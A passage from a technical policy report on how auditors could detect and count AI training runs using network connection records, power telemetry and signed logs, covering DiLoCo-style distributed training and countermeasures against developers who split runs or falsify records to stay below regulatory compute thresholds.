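This result shows that a volume threshold for counting jobs is hard to choose. At 2 gigabytes per second, the ordinary run would have taken about 83 minutes to send 10 terabytes. If the DiLoCo run took equally long, it averaged about 72 gigabytes an hour. That is below the threshold of 100 gigabytes an hour that separated the two jobs in the earlier 32-chip example, so that threshold would have missed the DiLoCo run.

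Sarbakysh and Moskvin also set an alert for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, which would easily catch the DiLoCo run. But in the 32-chip example, each chip sent 9 gigabytes an hour to a shared storage server. That threshold would have counted the two unrelated jobs as one unless the auditor had excluded storage traffic or checked its direction.

The prototype has serious limits, most of which Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. The monitor, which they call "trivially spoofable", is ordinary software running on the developer's own machines. A developer could also send short bursts of data between the 15-second samples, although a large total would eventually trigger the hourly alert. The monitor covered only the main Ethernet card and the PCIe connections inside each server, so it would have missed data sent over another network.

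Loading a model onto the GPUs also exceeded the limit of 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts of this kind, and note that loading sends data in only one direction, unlike training.

The test was also very small. It used four GPUs without NVLink and ran the text-generation model on a single server. Production systems often spread one copy of a model over many servers, which must exchange data for every token.

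With only two servers, the data's destination was obvious. To count jobs in a larger cluster, the monitor would have to record where data goes as well as how much is sent.

### Whether a chip is training

An auditor can also examine what each chip is doing without identifying which chips it works with. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings per second from NVIDIA GPUs, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Power is a useful clue because calculating gradients takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards, so training uses more energy per token.

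They also tried 20 families of disguises, such as mixing training with inference or slowing the chip down. In tests on servers with up to eight GPUs, the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that ran on multiple GPUs. It did worst when the attacker had studied an earlier version of the classifier. One such disguise used LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added weights, and escaped detection more than half the time. All these results assume that the operator cannot falsify the readings, and ensuring that would require new hardware protections.

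None of the nine readings identifies which other chips a chip is communicating with, so if 1,024 chips are all training, the classifier should give the same answer for every chip, whether they are working on one model or sixteen. An auditor could use the communication graph to count the groups and the classifier to determine which groups are training.

The graph could also help correct the classifier's mistakes. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the classifier mislabelled about 3 per cent of non-training work as training. Among 1,024 chips running a model for customers, about 31 would be mislabelled at any moment. If the graph showed all 1,024 in one group and the other 993 appeared to be doing inference, the auditor would have good reason to doubt those 31 results.

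### Parameter sweeps

Developers often train a model many times with different settings, such as learning rates, to find which work best. This parameter sweep might consist of sixteen runs on 64 chips each, all using the same model and training data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that experiments account for a significant amount of chip use, but they did not include any in their tests.

Small, short jobs are also common on commercial platforms. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the containers on Alibaba's cloud lasted less than an hour. Those with cheaper hardware were usually for debugging or testing. An auditor should therefore expect many small groups that appear and disappear within a day, even if nobody is splitting up a large run to hide it.

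In an ordinary sweep, the sixteen runs don't need to exchange gradients, so their chips form sixteen separate groups in the graph. Counting the groups gives the number of jobs. The runs may all report results to the same control program, but a volume threshold would remove those connections.

Timing is less reliable, because all the runs have the same model, hardware and batch size. A method that groups chips by how often their bursts repeat could count the whole sweep as one job. The auditor would need to follow the bursts long enough to see the runs drift out of step with each other.

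In some sweeps, the developer stops the worst runs partway through and restarts them with copies of the weights from the best. If the chips send these copies directly to each other, the graph will contain a few large transfers in one direction between groups that otherwise don't communicate. An average over the whole sweep could hide how rare these transfers were, so the auditor should check the hourly records. Once trained further, the copied weights would reflect training from two runs, and a rule would have to specify whether to count both.

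A run that fits on a single chip produces no chip-to-chip traffic, so in the graph that chip looks the same as an idle one. The auditor would need readings like Rahman and Tajdari's to tell them apart, and even these might not show that one chip was running several small experiments one after another.

### Inference on hundreds of chips

Running a large model can also require hundreds of chips to work together. Many systems use one set of chips to process the user's prompt and another to generate the answer. *ExpertPlex* (2026) mentions a setup for the model DeepSeek-V3 that used 32 GPUs for prompts and 320 for answers, and another that used 176 in total.

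Such systems can send a lot of data between servers. Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues (2026) describe models whose experts are spread over 96 GPUs in 12 servers in *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics*, a working draft submitted to the IETF. They add that a single large prompt can produce several gigabytes of intermediate results, which the chips that process the prompt must send to the chips that generate the answer.

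DeepSeek-V3 represents each token with 7,168 numbers and sends it to eight experts in each of 58 layers. With one byte per number on the way to the experts and two on the way back, this comes to roughly 10 megabytes per token. A chip that generated 1,000 tokens per second would send about 10 gigabytes per second, several times the traffic Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured between servers during training, although some of it would stay inside the chip's own server.

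This is consistent with their argument, because they would place the bandwidth limit around a whole copy of the model, which they say may occupy dozens or low hundreds of chips. Separate copies have little reason to communicate during inference, but in training they have to combine their gradients. Before applying the limit, though, an auditor would have to find out which chips hold each copy.

The graph can usually distinguish one large job from many small ones. The 352 chips in the first DeepSeek-V3 example should form one group, and a second set of 352 chips running another copy should form its own. Software that distributes customers' requests may connect the two groups, but requests are small. If the operator keeps each copy within one rack, the auditor will need NVLink records. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's models, describes spreading the model's experts over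 all 72 GPUs in a rack, so that traffic between experts never reaches the scale-out network.

The graph therefore shows how many separate inference jobs there are, but a group of 352 chips could just as well be training. The direction of traffic is a clue, because the intermediate results from prompts travel one way, from the chips that process prompts to those that generate answers, while chips in a ring all-reduce send and receive equal amounts. However, traffic to and from the experts goes both ways and can be much larger than the one-way traffic.

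Timing gives better evidence. Calabria and colleagues describe training traffic as periodic and predictable, and inference traffic as coming in bursts that depend on users' requests. The distinction could weaken if an operator saved up requests and processed them in regular batches. The auditor could then check the chips' power and memory readings.

### Reinforcement learning with separate pools of chips

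Reinforcement learning combines inference and training in one job, often with a separate pool of chips for each. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained this way. *Miles v0.1* (2026) presents software that can run both stages continuously. The software won't start in this mode unless each stage has its own GPUs.

The pool of training chips and the pool of generating chips may look like two jobs, since each has its own internal traffic and most of the chips in one never exchange data with the other. The main traffic between the pools is the new weights that the training chips send to the generating chips. In a test described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), sending 27 gigabytes of weights over NVLink took 0.019 seconds, less than 0.2 per cent of a training step.

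An hourly total would still show this connection clearly. If the chips send new weights about every 11 seconds, roughly how long the chips in that test took to generate their answers, they transfer almost 9 terabytes an hour. But a monitor that checks the current traffic rate only once every 15 seconds could miss most of the transfers.

The graph should therefore correctly show one job, provided the records cover the link between the pools. The records may miss this link if the pools are in different places. According to *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026), large jobs of this kind increasingly need to combine chips from several clusters. An auditor with records from only one cluster could mistake the generating pool for an ordinary inference service.

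Repeated weight updates help distinguish reinforcement learning from the release of a finished model, because after a release the inference chips may keep the same weights for weeks.

Pauses can provide further evidence that the two pools belong to one job. *When Shards Fly* (2026) studies systems in which both pools stop work until every generating chip has installed the new weights. Two unrelated jobs would be very unlikely to keep stopping at the same moments. In systems like Miles, training can continue while the generating chips pause to receive new weights, so the timing is less conclusive.

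Several training jobs may also share a pool of chips. For example, three jobs could send their practice answers to the same grading model, which would connect the jobs in the graph. A volume threshold should separate them in most cases, because answers and grades are mostly text. The grading model also receives no new weights from the jobs, so it lacks the heavy traffic that links a generating pool to its training chips.

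Other developers use the same chips for both stages. *CTRL* (2026) describes an example in which all the chips alternate between the two, spending 39 per cent of each step on training, 5 per cent on switching to the new weights, and most of the rest on generating answers. The graph correctly shows one group, but a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's might label the chips as doing inference more than half the time. An auditor who counted only their training time would miss much of the job's compute.

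### Successive jobs that pass on a checkpoint

A developer can also divide a large run into stages. The 54-day example on 16,384 chips could use up to 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer split it into eight jobs of just under a week, each would use at most 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If each later job started from the previous job's checkpoint, the final model would still have been trained by all eight.

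The auditor can't tell from the graph or the timing whether these are eight jobs or one. If the developer uses the same chips throughout, the auditor will find the same group in every stage, but eight unrelated jobs run on one cluster could look the same. If the developer switches to different chips, the records will show one group disappearing and another forming. A pause between stages isn't suspicious in itself, since large runs often stop and restart after a fault.

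Connection records may show little about the checkpoint. In data centres with the two networks that Avesani and colleagues describe, chips save and load checkpoints over the front-end network, so records from the back-end network would leave out both transfers. Records from the front-end network could show that the second job read a large amount of data from storage when it began, but not whether that data was the first job's checkpoint, another model or a set of training data.

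The auditor has better evidence if the chips pass the weights to each other directly. Zabreyko and colleagues built a system that moves running jobs to different GPUs to reduce congestion. It copies a job's state over the network from one machine's memory to another's, which added about nine seconds of overhead in their test. Connection records would show a large one-way transfer to the new chip, which would then start communicating with the old chip's peers. The auditor could reasonably count this as one job.

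Work can also pass from one job to another without transferring weights. Solar Open 2 was built by training several specialist models and then combining their abilities through distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of existing ones. The graph for the final job might include the chips running the specialists, but not necessarily the chips that trained them weeks earlier.

Chips could log a fingerprint of their weights at the start and end of each job, much as Shavit proposed for checks during training, to help an auditor connect successive jobs. If one job began with the weights another had ended with, the auditor could add their compute together. A developer could defeat a simple comparison by changing a single weight between jobs, so the developer would also have to explain any starting weights that matched neither an earlier job's final weights nor those of a newly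 initialised model.

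## Training runs spread across several data centres

A developer can split a training run across sites as well as over time. Suppose 2,000 H100s in one data centre and 2,000 in another train a single model for 54 days. If the auditor has records only from NVLink and each site's own scale-out network, the merging procedure gives two connected groups of 2,000 chips, because no recorded exchange joins them. As in the earlier example of selective reporting, each group would fall just under the EU threshold, but the whole run could be well over it.

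Also recording traffic on the link between the sites may not be enough, because low-communication training can send too little data over it to exceed a volume threshold suited to traffic inside a data centre.

### One company's sites or many people's chips

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates pools of chips in several distant places. In decentralised training, a community of contributors supplies the chips and no central body coordinates them. Both rely on the same technical advances. However, a company with five data centres can give an auditor five sets of records in one format, while a volunteer project may have thousands of contributors and nobody who can answer for all of them.

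Companies spread their training runs mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* found that it would be technically feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt run across 23 large data centres connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre.

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs in one building but has used more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings since Llama 4. Meta keeps tensor and expert parallelism within one zone of a building, and uses pipeline parallelism between zones and data parallelism between buildings. Slow links affect data parallelism least because a chip can send the gradients for one layer while still calculating those for another.

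In this system, 11.3 per cent of all traffic travels between buildings through a layer of aggregation switches at the top of each building's network. An auditor with records from those switches could easily tell that the buildings were working together. Without those records, each building would look like a separate cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs.

Meta plans to spread training over greater distances. Li and colleagues expect future models to need millions of GPUs in regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart. They have built a test system that imitates the distance with reels of fibre up to 500 kilometres long. They consider only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, so Meta's sites would still combine their gradients at every step and exchange large amounts of data.

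Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the company's Fairwater data centres as a network of sites that supports a single job. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that a dedicated long-distance network connects the sites, and the company can also use it to distribute other work, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heavy traffic between two Fairwater sites would therefore not prove that both were training the same model.

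Management software may help when a training run spans several data centres. NVIDIA has been adding support to NCCL for communication between data centres, according to the web page *multicluster training*. If one NCCL group included chips at two sites, the log from either site should show the size of the whole group.

### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets sites go hundreds of steps without exchanging anything. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, set out the method as follows:

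1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, *H*. The chips within a site communicate as usual, but the sites do not communicate with each other.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result, called an outer gradient, summarises everything the site has learned in those *H* steps.
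4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the starting weights. It uses momentum, which means that it also carries forward part of the change from earlier rounds.
6. Every site loads the updated weights and returns to step 2.

With *k* sites, the average in step 4 is:

Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ (starting weights − new weights at site *i*)

For example, if a weight starts at 1.00 and one site changes it to 0.90 and the other to 0.80, the outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, with an average of 0.15. Subtracting this average from 1.00 gives 0.85, the midpoint of the two sites' values. The momentum in step 5 would make the change slightly larger or smaller, depending on the earlier rounds.

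Douillard and colleagues tested the method on small models of 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight groups of chips trained a 150-million-parameter model for 64,000 steps and synchronised every 500, so they exchanged weights only 128 times. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of a model trained on the same amount of data with synchronisation at every step. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

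If a run like this were spread over two sites, an auditor who checked the traffic between them for one random minute would probably miss the exchanges. An auditor who kept hourly totals would be much more likely to detect them, because each of the 128 exchanges involves the whole model.

### Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo

The original DiLoCo method reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, because the sites exchange all their weights at once and wait for the exchange to finish. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev et al., 2025) makes three changes to the method.

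First, the sites divide the model into fragments of a few layers and synchronise them at different times. With two fragments and *H* = 100, they exchange one at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Second, they keep training during an exchange and merge in the result when it arrives. Third, they send each number in the outer gradient using four bits instead of the usual 16 or 32.

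In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, these changes let chips spend 95 per cent of their time computing with 1 to 5 gigabits per second between sites. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits per second respectively. Douillard and colleagues also trained a real model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. Training exchanged 1.10 terabytes of data, compared with 441 terabytes for ordinary data parallelism, and reached almost the same loss.

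*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes the remaining need for all the sites to keep pace with each other, by putting a synchroniser between them. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed and regularly reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser fetches it from the learners that have reported, waiting briefly for any that are slightly late. It then averages the fragments, giving more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, and sends the result to every learner.

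The published experiments used 24 fragments and synchronised each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was sent at every step. This produces a steady flow of data rather than the occasional large bursts that Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor detected.

The bandwidth needed is again small. In a simulation, training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres took 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 with four-bit numbers, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Google DeepMind has also tried the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The paper calls the comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning a large conventional run would arrange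 for faster links.

Decoupled DiLoCo also changes the shape of the communication graph. Learners exchange data only with the synchroniser, except when one that has been offline for a long time copies the model directly from another learner before rejoining. The synchroniser runs on ordinary processors, not AI chips. If an auditor left it out of the graph for that reason, a run with eight learners would normally look like eight separate jobs.

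The number of learners can change during a run. In one set of experiments, the team started with four learners and added up to twelve more for part of the time, to imitate using spare chips at night. Other experiments mixed different generations of Google's TPU chips. An auditor should therefore record each chip's model and the hours it took part, as with replaced chips in a single cluster.

Decoupled DiLoCo's software can record an "event tape" so that engineers can repeat a run exactly. The tape shows which learners communicated at each step, how many tokens each had processed, and when any failed or returned. An auditor could use it to find out which learners contributed to the model and how much work each had done. But the tape identifies learners rather than individual chips, and the developer controls the software that writes it.

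Later variants may make the graph harder to interpret. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces exact synchronisation with gradual mixing, so the learners' weights become similar without having to match. If each learner mixed its weights with only a few others at a time, the auditor would have to follow chains of exchanges between sites, as with chips in a ring.

### Why total volume matters more than speed

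Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, and each training step takes 10 seconds. At two bytes per parameter, each site has 2 terabytes of updates to send to the other.

If the sites synchronise at every step, the link has to carry 200 gigabytes per second in each direction. If they synchronise every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes, the average falls to 400 megabytes per second. Sending four-bit numbers would reduce the average to 100 megabytes per second.

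| Traffic in each direction | Every step | Every 500 steps | Every 500 steps, four-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 200 GB/s | 400 MB/s | 100 MB/s |
| Total per day | 17,300 TB | 35 TB | 8.6 TB |
| Total over 90 days | 1,560 PB | 3.1 PB | 0.78 PB |

A rule that counted only fast links would miss the second and third cases. A rate of 400 megabytes per second is 3.2 gigabits per second, about a hundredth of the 300 gigabits per second that the US government proposed as part of its reporting threshold for clusters under Executive Order 14110. But over 90 days the sites would send each other about 3 petabytes, enough for more than 1,500 copies of the model. An auditor who kept a running total for each pair of sites would notice this traffic even if the link was never busy.

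The auditor has to add up the traffic between whole groups of chips, as with thinly spread traffic inside a data centre. If each site has 10,000 chips and each chip sends an equal share of the update, one chip sends only about 144 megabytes an hour. But the two sites would exchange 1,440 gigabytes an hour in each direction, well above the 100-gigabyte threshold used in the earlier 32-chip example.

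Large totals can also have innocent causes, such as copying training data to a second site or keeping a backup there. These transfers go mostly one way, while sites that train together send and receive similar amounts. Copying a finished 2-terabyte model to another site every day would total 180 terabytes over 90 days, about 6 per cent of the total for the run synchronised every 500 steps. The gap would be narrower if the run synchronised using four-bit numbers.

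Any threshold depends heavily on how often the sites synchronise. With the 24-step interval from the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, each site in the example would exchange an average of 8.3 gigabytes per second with the synchroniser in each direction, or 65 petabytes over 90 days. If a model had only 10 billion parameters but took as long per step, two sites synchronising every 500 steps would exchange only about 31 terabytes in 90 days, which routine copying could easily produce. The auditor would need to look for regular exchanges of equal size as well as a large total.

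### Identifying chips at the other end of a long-distance link

Data takes an indirect route between sites. A server may copy it from the chips into main memory, as in Decoupled DiLoCo. The server's network card then sends it through several switches to a gateway, the device that connects the site to the outside world, and it passes through similar devices at the other end. An identity check between two neighbouring devices covers only one step of this route. The gateway may also replace the server's internal address with its own, so the receiving site cannot identify the server that sent the data.

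One solution is to send chip identities with the data. Each chip could sign a hash of its update before sending it, and the receiving chips could check the signature no matter how many devices had relayed the update. This would not work if a synchroniser averaged the updates, because the average would not match any of the signed hashes. The synchroniser would then have to either sign a list of the chips whose updates it had used, as a switch that adds up gradients would, or pass on the list of contributors that Petrie and Aarne propose.

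Gateways could instead keep their own signed records. Each entry would list the remote gateway, the local server, the time, and the number of bytes sent in each direction. The gateway would not need to read the data, so the developer could encrypt it. Meta's aggregation switches would be a natural place to record traffic between buildings. The gateway device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* could supply much of the same information.

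The local server's identity is important because most sites run several jobs. Suppose sites A and B each have a group of 2,000 chips and an unrelated group of 500. If the gateways record only that A and B exchanged 3 petabytes, the auditor cannot tell which groups to join. If they also record that the traffic passed between servers in the two larger groups, the auditor can merge those groups into one of 4,000. The records inside each site identify the other chips in the merged group.

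To compare the two gateways' records, the auditor needs their clocks to agree. At a steady 400 megabytes per second, a difference of one minute would shift 24 gigabytes from one hourly total to the next, which is less than 2 per cent of an hour's traffic. The discrepancy could be much larger with the original DiLoCo. If the sites sent a 2-terabyte update in a single burst of less than a minute, one gateway might record it before 10 o'clock and the other after. Running totals would avoid this problem because both would include the burst by the end of the next hour. The auditor should also allow for resent packets.

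The sites also need compatible registers of chip identities. If one operator listed chips by serial number and another by UUID, an auditor might count a chip twice after it moved from one site to the other. Private network addresses would need a site label, because different operators can use the same addresses.

These problems are greater when the operators are competitors. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* discusses "compute structuring", in which a developer avoids oversight by dividing a run among several cloud providers. The paper suggests that an investigator might detect this from the volume of data and the IP addresses involved, but that it would be difficult unless the providers shared information. Each provider's records would contain only its own side of the exchange and an IP address belonging to someone else.

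National borders may add legal obstacles. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) examine whether European countries could train a frontier model by linking data centres that are each too small to do it alone. They estimate Europe's operational capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, compared with 1.4 million in the United States. They recommend that the EU clarify how its rules on data protection and sovereignty apply to training data that crosses borders within the Union. An auditor of such a run would also need to know how those rules apply to connection records, since logs held in one country would have to be matched with logs held in another.

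### Pooling chips over the internet

Decentralised projects have much slower links and less reliable members. The company Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world, some with connections as slow as 80 megabits per second. Snewin explains in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the company divided the model into a pipeline of stages, so no participant had to hold all of it. Sending one set of intermediate results from one stage to the next would have taken more than 5 seconds over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The team compressed the results about a hundredfold, which cut the time to about 0.05 seconds.

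Participants could join or leave at any time, so the system needed its own record of who was present. Members found each other through a shared directory stored across many machines. An "authorizer" admitted new members, and a monitoring program collected measurements from the directory and stored them. An auditor could get a useful list of participants from these components if the organisers cooperated. A fully peer-to-peer project would have no organisers to ask, although Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet achieved fully peer-to-peer training.

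Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes that slow connections are unlikely to limit decentralised training any time soon. Its main example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model whose contributors trained separately for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising. Epoch AI estimates that with stronger compression they could have trained a model eight times as large, which would justify about 64 times as much compute.

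Adding participants makes training less efficient, because their copies of the model drift apart between synchronisations. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If this pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run to produce an equally good model.

Getting enough chips is a bigger problem. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised ones. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts they will. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. That would cross the EU threshold but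 fall well short of the frontier.

### Rahman's simulator

A well-funded developer might have other reasons to spread out its chips. Rahman (2026) asks in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* whether a developer could avoid oversight by training on many small groups of chips, called nodes, each below the size at which a regulator requires registration. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose proposed treaty would require owners to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. He assumes that each node stays below this limit and has an internet connection of 100 megabits per second.

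Rahman also limits the run to 740 days. If chips and software keep improving and budgets keep growing, a developer who starts later can overtake one who started too early. The longest sensible run is one divided by the sum of the three growth rates, which is about four and a half months at recent rates. Rahman assumes much slower growth under the treaty, at 6 per cent a year for hardware, 50 per cent for software and 3 per cent for spending, which gives about two years.

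His simulator estimates how much useful training the nodes could do. It starts with the number of operations they perform and multiplies it by an efficiency factor, η, which is itself a product:

η = η(H) × η(compression) × η(replicas) × η(activations)

The first term accounts for the loss from synchronising only every *H* steps, and the second accounts for the loss from compressing the updates. The third, usually the most important, accounts for copies of the model drifting apart, and ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 in most of his examples. The last applies only if a copy of the model is split between nodes. The result is the compute a single cluster would need for the same training.

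A further adjustment, χ, accounts for the limited memory of small nodes. If that limit forces a developer to train too small a model on too much data, a centralised run could reach the same quality with less compute.

| Compute threshold | Estimated hardware cost | Nodes | Equivalent compute after adjusting for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's proposed treaty) | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
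| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 34 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

A developer could cross all three thresholds with nodes too small to register, but at the highest threshold the model would be worth only about a fifth of the compute used. The efficiency factor, η, also affects how the law would count these runs. In the 10²⁵ example, η is 0.37, so the nodes would actually perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator who counted all of them would find the run well above the threshold.

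These estimates go far beyond existing experiments. Rahman based the main efficiency factors on models of up to 16 billion parameters with up to 16 copies, and extended them to models 10 to 300 times larger with up to 250 times more copies. He also assumes that the developer has enough good training data, which may not hold at 10²⁶ FLOP. He thinks the finding that distributed runs can cross the thresholds is robust, but the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP are not.

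Rahman and Epoch AI agree that slow connections would not stop a large run. Their conclusions about the future differ because they consider different developers. Epoch thinks loosely organised projects are unlikely to gather enough chips before 2030. Rahman assumes that somebody is willing to buy the chips. He accepts that the extra cost makes little sense for companies now, but argues that strict regulation could change that.

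### Countermeasures and the covered chip cluster

Rahman rates six possible countermeasures and recommends the last four in this table:

| Countermeasure | Effect on non-state developers | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
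| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold for registration | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

He has little confidence in monitoring internet traffic because most of it is encrypted and each node would need less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the speed of an average American home connection. An outside observer could see only the volume and destination of the data, and a developer could disguise both. Gateway records would not solve this, since the operator of an unregistered node would have no reason to install a gateway that reported to the regulator.

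Connection records could be more useful after an inspection. Rahman notes that finding a single node may provide evidence about the rest of the network. A log of the node's peers would be such evidence, provided the manufacturer had built recording into the chips before selling them. He adds that inspectors should visit suspected nodes at the same time, because methods like Decoupled DiLoCo can continue training after losing some nodes.

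His work has already led MIRI to change its draft treaty, which requires the registration of any "covered chip cluster". This term originally meant a set of chips, or a networked cluster, with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced that the definition would also include clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have this much memory.

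In the basic form of DiLoCo, every node holds a complete copy of the model, so a node's memory limits the size of the model. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a node built from them could stay below the limit on computing power and still hold a large model. According to Rahman, the new threshold would reduce the largest model that fits on an unregistered node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer could split a larger model between nodes, but would then have to send intermediate results over the internet.

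MIRI and Rahman both estimate that a developer would need about five times as many nodes under the new definition. In its announcement, MIRI estimates that the cost would nearly double for frontier-scale models, while Rahman's paper gives an increase of roughly 50 per cent for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

The definition of a networked cluster stayed the same. Chips belong to one if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together". The two sites in the trillion-parameter example would fail the bandwidth test when they synchronised every 500 steps, since they would average only 3.2 gigabits per second, but they would still count as one cluster because they were working on the same job. MIRI acknowledges that the shared-workload test is hard to enforce, as the owner of a node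 could deny that it was part of a larger run. For registered sites, a signed record of 3 petabytes exchanged in each direction would make that denial much less believable.

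## Missing and false connection records

An auditor can group chips correctly only if the connection records are complete, meaning that they include every exchange that matters and none that didn't take place. An exchange matters if it is large enough, alone or combined with others, to affect which chips the auditor groups together. In the earlier 32-chip example, the traffic between a job's servers mattered, but the chips' reports to the monitoring server did not.

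Missing records can make one large job look like several small ones or leave chips out of the count, while false records can make unrelated jobs look like one. A developer trying to stay below a compute threshold usually gains more from missing records than from false ones.

### Comparing the records at both ends

If both chips on a link keep logs, the auditor has two records of each exchange. Suppose chips A, B, C and D form a ring in which each sends 900 gigabytes an hour to the next. The developer hands over the logs from A, B and D but not from C.

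| Exchange | Sender's log | Receiver's log |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 900 GB | 900 GB |
| B to C | 900 GB | Missing |
| C to D | Missing | 900 GB |
| D to A | 900 GB | 900 GB |

C still appears in the logs of B and D, so the auditor can count four chips and work out how much data C sent and received. The merging procedure also gives the right group, because every exchange appears in at least one log.

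If the logs from C and D were missing, A's log would still list D and B's log would still list C, but no log would show the exchange between C and D. If only A's log remained, it would list B and D but not C. A chip in a ring therefore disappears from the records only if its own log and both its neighbours' logs are missing. For a chip with 40 peers to disappear, 41 logs would have to be missing.

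Connection records make selective reporting much harder, because the auditor could ask for the logs of any unreported chips that appear in them. Those logs would list more chips, whose logs the auditor could request in turn. The developer could refuse, but Shavit argues that refusing would itself suggest guilt, as it does in a financial audit.

The developer could also hand over a false log. If C's log shows 50 gigabytes received from B, but B's shows 900 gigabytes sent to C, at least one log is wrong. Smaller differences may be innocent, because packets in transit, dropped packets and slightly different clocks all make the counts differ. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) compared byte counters in a large network linking distant sites, using five-minute periods over two weeks. On 95 per cent of links, the counters at the two ends differed by less than 4 per cent.

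CrossCheck, a system for finding errors in network data, treats two readings as equal if they are within 5 per cent of each other. In the example, this tolerance would allow a difference of 45 gigabytes but not 850. Hourly totals should need a smaller tolerance, because packets in transit and clock errors affect a smaller share of a longer period. An auditor would still need new measurements to set the tolerance for AI chips, because the 5 per cent figure comes from links between routers.

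When the records from the two ends of a link disagree, other devices may show which is right. A router sends on nearly everything it receives, so if it receives 200 gigabytes and sends 120 over all but one of its links, it should have sent about 80 over the last. In the network that Krentsel and colleagues measured, the totals entering and leaving a router matched to within 0.21 per cent for 95 per cent of routers. An auditor could make the same calculation for a switch between B and C. It would not work for chips, which create and use up data, or for switches that copy packets or sum their contents.

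In simulations, CrossCheck raised no false alarms even when up to 30 per cent of the readings were missing or wrong. But Krentsel and colleagues designed it to find bugs, not to catch someone who changes many readings so that they agree with each other. An auditor would need some way to stop a developer from rewriting the logs.

### Signing each other's records

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a way for computers to hold evidence about each other's logs. Applied to chips B and C, it would work as follows:

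1. Before sending data, B adds an entry to its log and calculates a hash from that entry and the previous hash.
2. B signs the new hash and sends it with the data.
3. C checks the signature, adds its own entry containing B's signed hash, and sends back a signed hash of its own log.

Because each hash depends on the one before, changing or deleting an entry changes every later hash. If B deletes its entry, C still has signed proof that the entry existed. C cannot invent a delivery from B, because it would not have B's signature. If B kept two versions of its log to show different people, the hashes it had signed would not all fit into one chain.

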